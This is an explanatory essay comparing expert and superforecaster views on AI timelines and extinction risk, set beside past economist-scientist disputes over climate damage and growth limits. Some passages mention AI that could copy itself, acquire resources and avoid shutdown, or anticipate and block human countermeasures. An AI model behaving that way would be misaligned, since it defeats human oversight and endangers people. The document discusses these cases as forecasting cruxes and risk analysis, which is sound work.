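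In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, in which AI first automates programming and then the choice of experiments. The model includes the feedback between AI and AI research that Cunningham and colleagues studied. With median settings, the model's date for AI that can replace a leading company's best programmers is December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the superexponential version of the old model.

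About two of the five years' difference came from giving automated research a smaller effect, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and including the computing power that experiments need added about another. The remaining year came from revised estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows. The forecasters said these improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

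Their conclusion still depends heavily on the feedback. In 38% of the new simulations, improvement in choosing experiments is enough to make AI progress accelerate once AI does all the research. With median settings, it is not enough, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. Kokotajlo found that replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth delayed his date for automated programming by five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, the date moved up to 2030.

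The project says openly that only some of the settings rest on data and the rest are guesses. Lifland moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found. That was prudent after the errors in the first model, but his final forecast therefore rests on his judgment as well as on the equations.

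## Have debate and new evidence narrowed the gap over AI?

Since 2022, superforecasters and AI experts have argued at length, and AI has advanced faster than most of them expected. The two groups now forecast similar progress over the next few years, but there is little sign that their estimates of extinction risk have moved closer. How surprising this is depends on how much evidence it would take to narrow that gap.

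### How much evidence would close the gap?

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 would take someone from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament to the AI experts' 3%. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group of skeptics and a group of people concerned about AI, who were much further apart. Their medians were 0.10% and 25%. Dividing the higher odds by the lower gives the likelihood ratio that would move someone from one figure to the other:

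(0.25/0.75) ÷ (0.001/0.999) ≈ 333

A sign as strong as the car's warning light, with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise a skeptic's probability from 0.10% to 1%. A second independent sign of that strength would raise it to 9%, and a third to 50%. The move from 0.10% to 1% takes as much evidence as the move from 9% to 50%, though it is much smaller in percentage points. Skeptics can therefore change their minds a good deal and still give a very low probability.

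### Two months of argument between skeptics and concerned experts

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put extinction through AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The organizers picked the two groups because they disagreed strongly with each other, so the 333-fold difference does not show how far apart typical superforecasters and AI researchers are.

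Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

McCluskey had complained that the tournament spread people's attention over too many questions. This project had one subject and lasted eight weeks. The skeptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

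At the end, the skeptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, so the difference in odds had fallen from 333-fold to about 208-fold. Even this overstates the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they were responding to the attention AI risk was getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. No one in the concerned group raised their estimate. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. The most worried skeptic finished at 2%, close to the 2.4% of the least worried member of the concerned group.

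Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. They may have understood the concerned group's individual arguments without seeing that the group regarded disaster as the default.

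The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains part of the gap. For an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, a 47-fold difference in odds.

Small changes of opinion are also common when scholars try adversarial collaboration on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% said the work had changed beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. All had completed a collaboration, so the sample leaves out those who gave up. The skeptics and concerned participants were therefore not unusually stubborn, although most of the surveyed scholars could run new experiments together, which nobody can do for extinction.

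### Which events by 2030 would change their minds?

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", meaning events whose outcome would change someone's estimate. They turned the most promising into 37 questions, all but one about events by 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The table shows the groups' medians for five events. The changes in odds are calculated from the starting medians of 25% and 0.10%.

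| Event by 2030 | Concerned group's estimate if it happens | Change in odds | Skeptics' estimate if it happens | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 40% | × 2 | 0.20% | × 2 |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | None | 1% | × 10 |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction through AI at 5% or more | 28% | × 1.2 | 1% | × 10 |
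| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 6% | ÷ 5 | 0.10% | None |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI | 2% | ÷ 16 | 0.10% | None |

The skeptics' answers show that evidence could change their minds. Most found theoretical arguments unconvincing but would take a demonstration of dangerous abilities seriously. The break-ins of 2026 do not settle whether AI has demonstrated such abilities, because that requires an evaluator to conclude that it can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a test.

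Each group would change its estimates most if people like its own members changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would assume that those people had seen surprising new information. That is a sensible way to learn from others, but it can keep groups in disagreement if they trust different people. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about safety researchers would not change their estimate at all if those researchers changed their minds. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

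The finding about dangerous abilities was the event most likely to bring the groups together, but it was expected to narrow the gap only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake puts the risk at about 0.2% and would barely change this either way. Yael puts it at 22.9%, and would raise it to 30.5% if an evaluator reported these abilities by the deadline or lower it to 19.4% if not. The gap between them would therefore grow to about 30 percentage points or shrink to about 19. Blake gives such a report a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Combining these forecasts into one of 22% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, roughly 5% smaller than the present 22.7.

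The expected gap does not shrink by Yael's own forecast. Someone who reasons consistently cannot expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. The 5% appears only because Blake considers the report less likely than Yael does. The same rule applies to the skeptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.10% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.10%.

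Faster economic growth would do surprisingly little to settle the disagreement. Neither group's median estimate would change if American growth averaged 4% or more from 2023 to 2030. Growth of more than 15% in the world economy in some year before 2070 would matter more, but ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimate. Some thought such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would show that people had kept powerful AI under control.

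### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups disagreed much less about whether AI would eventually do great harm. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or reduce average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
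| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

These figures are medians, so the periods do not add up exactly. Both groups also thought that AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

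The skeptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, and robots to improve more slowly than software. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Several did not find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

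The two groups' agreement about the year 3023 suggests that they disagreed mainly about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be. The agreement is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody has a track record of forecasting so far ahead.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. The two groups started from different reference classes, and the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were very useful for forecasting. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned participants might reason this way only about AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it will happen, whereas someone who expects continuity can point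 to the record. If so, the concerned participants may use long arguments because of what they already believe, rather than believing it because of the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues proposed asking the same people about other subjects, which would help to settle this. They also wanted to know whether professional training contributed to the difference.

### Who was right about AI progress from 2022 to 2025?

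Some of the tournament's short-run questions have resolved, and the experts did better on AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarized the results for 38 of 172 questions. Four concerned tests of AI ability: a set of competition mathematics problems, a broad knowledge exam, a reading test, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

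| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Reading (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models probably caused all four, so the evidence is much weaker. It still counts against the superforecasters, who had made a similar mistake before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a test that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress by the widest margin. In the second year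 the machine learning researchers' forecasts improved, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress, evidently adjusting too slowly even on questions where they could see the previous year's results.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tons that year, whereas the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tons and the experts 600,000. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected technology in general to advance quickly.

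The participants' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of extinction risk. Skill could still matter, because with only 38 questions, many of them related, luck heavily affects each person's score and can hide a real connection. The forecasters were also too similar in accuracy for the scores to separate them well. Individually, they did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change, because many questions asked about rare events or slow trends.

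Even if one group had clearly been more accurate so far, that would still be weak evidence about its forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question in the competition that tested superforecasters was open for 214 days. They also cite a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which experts beat simple base rates on some questions even 25 years ahead, but were much less accurate than over two years. Nobody knows how much accuracy remains after 78 years. Being right about an olympiad medal also shows little about how well someone can predict a society's response to danger.

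### Did forecasts of AI and of its risks change by 2026?

The superforecasters have since raised their expectations. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale rates electricity, the technology of a century, as an 8 and agriculture as a 9. Among the 264 panelists who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months because the superforecasters raised their forecasts more than the experts did.

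Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's experts include many economists and policy researchers, so they may be more cautious than the AI experts of 2022.

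Even these forecasts may prove too low. The median expert and superforecaster predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of about three and a half hours with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The AI Futures Project, which already forecast much earlier dates, has changed its forecasts less in 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, because the model and the evidence behind it had improved.

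Much less is known about whether estimates of extinction risk moved too. Nobody seems to have asked the tournament's participants again for the odds of extinction by 2100. The mean estimate in the AI Impacts surveys rose slightly between 2023 and 2024, but each survey reached different people. On the 2026 panel, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive. The superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's importance more than the experts had, but were still more optimistic about its effects.

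After the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction rose only to 1% when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. A superforecaster can therefore admit to having badly underestimated AI progress and still disagree with the experts about extinction.

### Why the estimates of risk hardly moved

People with different priors will keep disagreeing if the evidence is weak, even when they agree on what it means. On the question about a war between major powers, for example, both groups would double their odds and end up at 40% and 0.20%. The mathematician and economist Robert Aumann proved that fully rational people with the same prior must give the same probability once they know each other's estimates and know that everyone is reasoning rationally. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that assuming identical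 priors is problematic in practice. The participants knew one another's estimates well and still disagreed, so they must have had different priors or fallen short of perfect rationality, and probably both.

Some of the difference in priors may come from how people express ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes a die on which one side definitely has a star and three others might. A person who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, and one who counts every possible star will put it at 4/6. Their odds, 1 to 5 and 2 to 1, differ tenfold although they know the same facts. In the same way, someone who has seen no proof that AI will seek power could give a very different estimate from someone who has seen no proof that it won't.

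But different priors can't be the whole explanation, because the same event would then multiply both groups' odds by the same amount, and four of the five events in the table above would not. A finding of dangerous abilities would raise the median skeptic's odds tenfold and leave the concerned group's median unchanged. Some concerned participants already expected such a finding, and some thought it would show that evaluators were catching problems in time. The economists in the 2026 survey also disagreed more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about how capable AI would be.

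In another example, superforecasters predicted in early 2026 that by 2028 AI would beat a benchmark based on their own accuracy. Experts and the public expected this to take longer. But Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of the superforecasters thought this would mean little, because the benchmark uses human results from 2024 and includes many questions about weather, sports and financial data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its objections are reasonable.

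Much of the new evidence also has little to do with extinction. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100, so an olympiad medal that came years early was better evidence of when such AI would arrive than of whether it would cause extinction. Earlier arrival matters somewhat because it leaves people less time to prepare. But the medal does not show what goals a more powerful system would have or how governments would respond to the first serious accident, the questions on which the groups disagreed most.

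Most of the collaboration's questions will resolve by the end of 2030. Even the question each participant would learn most from would give the median participant only 5% to 10% as much information as knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Several surprises together might have a much larger effect, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants how they would respond to a combination.

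## Do economists and scientists split the same way on other questions?

If economists share a general assumption that people will adapt in time, they should also worry less than natural scientists about other large dangers. Climate change is the best test of this, because researchers have asked both groups the same numerical questions about it. The first such survey fits the prediction well, but later, larger ones fit it much less well.

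### The 1994 survey of climate damage

Nordhaus built one of the first models linking the climate and the economy long before he tested economic statistics for signs of an AI singularity. In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), he reported interviews with nineteen experts about what global warming would cost the world economy. According to Condon's *Damage Functions (Or Why I Am Mad at Economists)*, Nordhaus chose ten economists, four other social scientists and five people from the natural sciences and engineering.

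They considered three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. For each, they gave low, best-guess and high estimates of the percentage of world output that would be lost. *Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) reprinted the answers for the first and last scenarios from the eighteen who completed this part. The table shows the average best guesses. The group sizes come from matching the printed averages to the individual answers.

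| Group | Respondents | Loss from 3°C by 2090 | Loss from 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 2 | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 3 | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 13 | 1.5% | 3.9% |

For 3°C, the natural scientists' average was nearly nine times the mainstream group's. For 6°C, it was about ten times the mainstream group's printed average of 3.9%, but that group's thirteen individual answers average 5.5%, which makes the ratio about seven.

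These ratios depend on very few people. One natural scientist expected a 21% loss from 3°C of warming and the other expected 5%. Both figures were higher than any of the thirteen answers from the mainstream group, so field predicted opinion here. But one environmental economist answered 16.3%, while the other two answered 1.9% and 1.5%. Without the 16.3% answer, the environmental economists would have looked just like their mainstream colleagues.

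In one later analysis of the answers, Nordhaus discarded the three highest and three lowest estimates, a common and reasonable way to limit the influence of extreme answers. For 3°C of warming, this halves the average estimated loss from 3.6% to 1.8%. Roughgarden and Schneider pointed out that it also excluded every natural scientist. When they put the natural scientists' estimates into Nordhaus's model, the best carbon tax was about six times as high as in his original version.

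### What the two groups disagreed about

Part of the gap came from different ideas of what counts as damage. Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected large losses also said more of those losses would fall outside the national accounts, which leave out harm such as species extinction. An economist and a biologist could therefore agree about what would happen to a forest and still give different percentages for the damage.

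Some scientists also doubted that anyone could answer the question. Condon quotes a climate scientist who told Nordhaus, "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates" from a global average temperature alone. Storms, droughts and heat waves do the harm, and the climate models of the early 1990s were of little use for predicting them in any particular place.

The economists had reasons for their low figures. In 1991 Nordhaus had calculated that farming and forestry, which are highly sensitive to climate, made up only about 3% of American output. About 87% came from sectors such as manufacturing, finance and government, which he expected climate change to affect very little. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that this confuses climate with weather. A roof protects a factory from ordinary weather, it argues, but floods and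 fires can still destroy the building, and its workers cannot live where heat and humidity together become lethal. Factories also need energy, crops and minerals from outside.

The last of these objections matters most, because a sector's share of output can be a poor guide to how much the economy needs it. If the most sensitive 3% of the economy loses half its output, counting by shares gives a total loss of 1.5%. But if the missing goods are hard to replace, with the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 that economists use in models of AI bottlenecks, the loss is 2.9%. If the sector loses 90% of its output, the estimated loss is 2.7% when counting by shares and 21% when allowing for this difficulty. Counting by shares is therefore a fair approximation for mild damage, but not for the severe damage that worried the natural scientists. In this case at least, some of the disagreement came from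 knowledge of physiology and ecosystems that few economists had.

### Did the gap persist?

*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck 2018) is the largest direct comparison since then. In 2016 Pindyck, an economist at MIT, wrote to 6,833 people who had published highly cited work on climate change. He asked them for the most likely loss of world GDP in 2066 and 2150 if governments took no further steps to cut emissions, and for the odds of losses of various sizes in 2066. About 9% sent usable answers, from which he calculated a social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide.

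| Measure | Economists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely loss of GDP in 2066 | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Most likely loss of GDP in 2150 | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Carbon cost, averaged over individuals | $174 | $316 |
| Carbon cost from pooled answers, extreme losses least likely | $149 | $200 |
| Carbon cost from pooled answers, intermediate | $262 | $260 |
| Carbon cost from pooled answers, extreme losses most likely | $348 | $270 |

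For 2066 the climate scientists' estimate was 1.4 times the economists', and for 2150 the two were almost equal. Pindyck concluded that climate scientists' beliefs imply a much higher carbon cost than economists' beliefs do. That holds when he calculated a cost for each person and averaged the results. When he fitted one probability curve to each group's answers, the gap shrank, vanished or reversed, depending on which of three curve shapes he used. All three fitted the economists' answers about equally well.

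Opinions also varied far more within the sample than between the two groups. Even after Pindyck dropped the most extreme answers, individual estimates of the most likely loss in 2066 ranged from 2% to 30%.

Differences between the surveys could explain some of the change in economists' answers between 1994 and 2016. Nordhaus fixed the amount of warming, whereas Pindyck fixed the date and let respondents judge how much warming would occur by then. Pindyck's economists had also all published influential work on climate, while most of Nordhaus's economists specialized in something else. It is fairer to compare Pindyck's economists with Nordhaus's environmental economists. The average for Nordhaus's natural scientists was only twice that of his environmental economists, although that ratio means little because the two groups had only five people in total.

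Other surveys of specialists found similar results. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, surveyed 365 economists who had published on climate in leading journals. On average they expected 3°C of warming to cost about 10% of GDP, an estimate much closer to that of the natural scientists in 1994 than to that of the mainstream economists. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) invited 2,169 economists to a larger survey, and 738 took part. They widely agreed that reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably be worth the cost. PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* describes them as more alarmed than economists had been five years earlier.

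Economic training evidently does not prevent people from expecting serious harm. But as with AI safety researchers, the surveys do not show whether these economists became worried by studying the subject or chose to study it because they were already worried.

Economists also disagree widely on questions within their own field. *Discounting Disentangled* cites a survey in which Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 fellow economists which interest rate to use when weighing future climate damage against present costs. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. At a rate of 1%, preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $370 today, but at 4% it is worth only $20. Two economists who forecast the same damage could therefore disagree about whether it is an emergency.

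### Growth and the environment, forty years later

The question that divided people in 1972, whether economic growth can continue on a finite planet, is still open. *Scientists' views on economic growth versus the environment* (Drews and van den Bergh, 2017) reports a 2015 survey that asked researchers whether world growth is compatible with limiting warming to 2°C, and whether and why growth might end. The 814 respondents included growth theorists, general economists, environmental and ecological economists, other social scientists and natural scientists.

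Only 12% of the people invited to take the survey replied. According to *Whither economics*, a blog post about the survey, the rate was 22% among those invited because they had published in the journal *Environmental and Resource Economics*. Economists who already worked on the environment were therefore overrepresented, so the survey probably makes economists as a whole look more concerned about the environment than they are.

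ESCP's *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers* reports a later survey of 789 researchers who had published on climate policy. The survey distinguished green growth, the view that economies can expand while protecting the environment, from "degrowth", the view that rich economies should shrink, and "agrowth", the view that GDP should no longer be treated as a goal. Of the researchers surveyed, 73% preferred agrowth or degrowth.

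Corporate Knights' *Green growth or 'degrowth'?* reports that economists favored green growth most, as their reaction to *The Limits to Growth* would suggest, but that engineers favored it too. Environmental researchers and social scientists other than economists were the most skeptical, so the split was not between economics and science. Engineers also seem to have changed sides, since the core of the MIT team that predicted overshoot came from engineering and management.

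Where respondents lived mattered at least as much as what they had studied. In the European Union, 86% were skeptical of green growth, while more than half of those from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, supported it. Skepticism therefore differed by at least 36 percentage points among people who study the same subject. Researchers in poorer countries have obvious reasons to value growth, and the question is partly about what governments should do, so the answers reflect values as well as expectations.

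### Were optimists or pessimists more accurate?

Superforecasters have been more consistent than economists. In the 2022 tournament, they gave lower odds of extinction than the specialists did for every major source, including AI. Their median for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was about 0.07%, compared with 0.55% among the nuclear specialists. For engineered diseases, the figures were 0.01% and 1%. Superforecasters may start from the assumption that disasters of any kind are unlikely, or they may be better at using very small probabilities.

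It would be easier to judge such a prior if either optimists or pessimists had a better record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for such a difference in the tens of thousands of forecasts he collected from 284 experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One of the ways he classified the experts was as "boomsters", who trusted human ingenuity to keep growth going, or "doomsters", who expected it to run into ecological limits. This is close to the division between Simon and Ehrlich.

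Whether experts were boomsters or doomsters didn't make much difference to their accuracy, and neither did their politics or professional background. How they reasoned mattered more. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who explained everything by one big idea. The second group did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty. Most of the questions concerned politics and economics over a few years, so the result cannot show whether boomsters or doomsters are right about the next century. But it suggests that a person's general optimism or pessimism about growth is a poor reason to trust or dismiss their forecasts.

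### How could researchers separate training from selection?

Besides training and selection, a gap between two fields could come from political values, which may influence both the careers people choose and the forecasts they make. People in one field may also know something that people in the other do not. Physiologists, for example, know how much heat a human body can survive.

To distinguish these causes, researchers would have to question students before their first course and again several years later. In an invented example, new economics students expect, on average, that 3°C of warming will cost 4% of output, and new biology students expect 8%. Five years later the averages are 3% and 12%. Selection accounts for the initial four-point gap, which then grew by five points during the degree.

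People who choose different subjects might drift apart anyway, so the study would also need a comparison group. The best one would use a lottery for places on a popular course, since only chance would separate the students who got in from those who did not. The researchers could ask about politics at the start to see how much of the early gap reflects political values. They could also give both groups the same briefing on heat, crops and adaptation. If the gap then closed, it was probably caused by missing knowledge rather than different assumptions.

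Nobody seems to have run such a study on forecasts of ecological collapse, climate damage or AI risk. Economists have come closest in research on generosity. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) found evidence of both effects in donations by students at the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less from the beginning, which suggests selection, while students in other subjects gave less after taking an economics course, which suggests training. Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits studied students at Yale Law School, which assigns new students to teachers at random. In experiments with real money, students whose teachers had a background in economics cared more about the total payout and less about equal shares than students whose teachers came from the humanities.

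These studies show that even brief contact with economics can change what people value, but they don't show that it changes what people expect to happen. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly collects forecasts from the same people. Because they had already chosen their professions when they joined, the panel can show how they respond to new evidence but not how they came to disagree.

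## How closely do the two disputes match?

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that if someone built superhuman AI, everyone on earth would most likely die. The same week, Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, compared him to Ehrlich in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). It quoted Ehrlich's old forecast that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and called both men fatalists who would never admit to being wrong. It also warned that such fears do harm. Alarm about overpopulation had encouraged forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, and Yudkowsky now wanted governments to be ready to bomb rogue data centers.

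*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists AI among imaginary catastrophes, alongside the population bomb and peak oil. It assumes what it needs to prove when it says the question is not whether the people warning about AI are right, "since they are not". Economists don't seem to have published a similar comparison.

Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to demand evidence from confident scientists, but it doesn't show whether people can control AI. To address that question, critics must find a flaw in the argument about AI itself. Pessimists Archive tried by attacking Yudkowsky's comparison between superhuman AI and a chess program. It argued that chess, unlike anything in the real world, has fixed rules and can be practiced by a computer against itself millions of times.

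A worried reader replied in the comments that this explains why computers mastered chess first, and that AI already handles many messier tasks. The reader added that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns, but perhaps only after AI has become dangerous. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on 20 watts, and computers have neither limit. The reader thought it would be very hard to beat a smarter enemy.

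The best reply to the comparison with Ehrlich is that a hostile AI, unlike a shortage, might anticipate what people would do and prevent it. In the 1970s, people used ingenuity to overcome scarcity. Plant breeders developed better wheat, and telephone companies replaced copper with glass fiber. Those successes are less reassuring if an AI could block similar efforts. The reply still assumes that the AI would be hostile and that people could not use other AI systems to defend themselves.

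### What the two disputes have in common

In both disputes, the worried side describes growth that feeds on itself and a society that responds too late. In World3, factories produce more factories, and the damage from pollution appears years after the emissions. In the AI argument, better AI speeds up AI research while governments are still debating the previous generation of systems. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months and a law takes two years to pass, that length will be 64 times greater when the law passes. Task length measures ability rather than danger, but the example shows why they worry about delay.

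In both disputes, the critics expect people to adapt. Economists in the 1970s expected this to happen through prices and invention, while skeptics about AI risk expect it to happen through regulation, cautious firms and monitoring.

Both disputes are also about outcomes that may be decades away, and early evidence fits either side's view. World3's runs were hard to tell apart until about 2020, and a mathematics medal for AI is little evidence for or against extinction. These similarities help explain why the arguments last so long, but they don't show that the same side is right in both.

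### Easy substitution then, hard substitution now

The production function that Solow and Stiglitz used for resources has the same form as the model of AI bottlenecks. The table applies it to both cases. Each case starts with two equally important inputs, 100 units of each, and an output of 100.

| Change | Output if σ = 0.5 (hard substitution) | Output if σ = 2 (easy substitution) |
|---|---|---|
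| The resource falls from 100 to 1, and capital stays at 100 | 2 | 30 |
| AI's work rises from 100 to 10,000, and people's work stays at 100 | 198 | 3,025 |

In both rows, one input ends up a hundred times as plentiful as the other. If substitution is hard, the scarcer input determines output, so the economy collapses when resources run short and barely doubles when AI becomes abundant. If substitution is easy, the economy keeps almost a third of its output when resources run short and grows thirtyfold when AI becomes abundant. Economists who doubted collapse in the 1970s therefore had to believe that substitution was easy, while those who doubt explosive growth from AI because of bottlenecks have to believe that it is hard.

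This reversal is an inference from the equations, and the published comparisons do not mention it. Economists can consistently hold both views, because copper may be much easier to replace than a nurse. But a fixed belief that everything is replaceable cannot explain both positions. People who expect explosive growth are closer to the 1970s optimists on this point, because they expect machines to replace workers almost everywhere.

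A belief that economies adjust gradually could explain both positions, though not perfectly. In the 1970s, economists' argument depended on substitutes arriving before resources ran short. Economists discussing AI today point out that factories took about forty years to make good use of electricity. An economy that slow might not have replaced a vital resource in time. Still, both positions expect total output to keep growing at roughly its usual rate. That expectation has held up well in rich countries, but during a period when no machine could replace people in general.

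Some economists now take seriously the possibility of a break with that record. According to a Cato Institute discussion, Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen were among hundreds of people who signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They expected that it could bring great wealth and large-scale job losses, though fearing job losses is different from fearing extinction. Stiglitz had helped build the case against collapse in 1974, so at least one of the earlier optimists doesn't assume that little will change.

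### Warnings from the people who build the technology

Some of the people warning about AI today, including Hinton and Bengio, helped invent the methods behind modern AI. The people who predicted in the 1970s that resources would run out did not run mines or oil companies. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2023 statement in which many AI scientists put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A comparable statement in 1972 would have come from leading mining geologists, warning that the ore was about to run out.

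Researchers who build AI systems see the systems' failures before outsiders do, and a warning can damage the researchers' work. But companies may gain from such warnings, because talk of enormous power attracts investors and strict rules can burden smaller rivals. The researchers' expertise is also less useful for judging the later steps of the argument, where superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most. Their alarm is therefore better evidence for the early steps than for extinction.

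### A model without data and an argument without a model

Nordhaus complained in 1973 that Forrester had built a model of the world without testing its relationships against data, while Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained fifty years later that people worried about AI had no model at all. He asked them for a more convincing case in an interview linked in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023). *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that after twenty years of discussion "there isn't a single model done". He pointed out that anyone can examine models of COVID or climate change, criticize their assumptions and test them against data.

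One reader answered with a story about chimpanzees and ground sloths. Ten million years ago, nobody could have built a model, tested against data, showing that the descendants of chimpanzees would endanger the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. An observer would have had to guess that the chimpanzees' descendants would invent weapons. The story shows that a danger can be real before anyone can model it, but it doesn't help anyone tell real dangers from imaginary ones, because people could defend any prophecy the same way.

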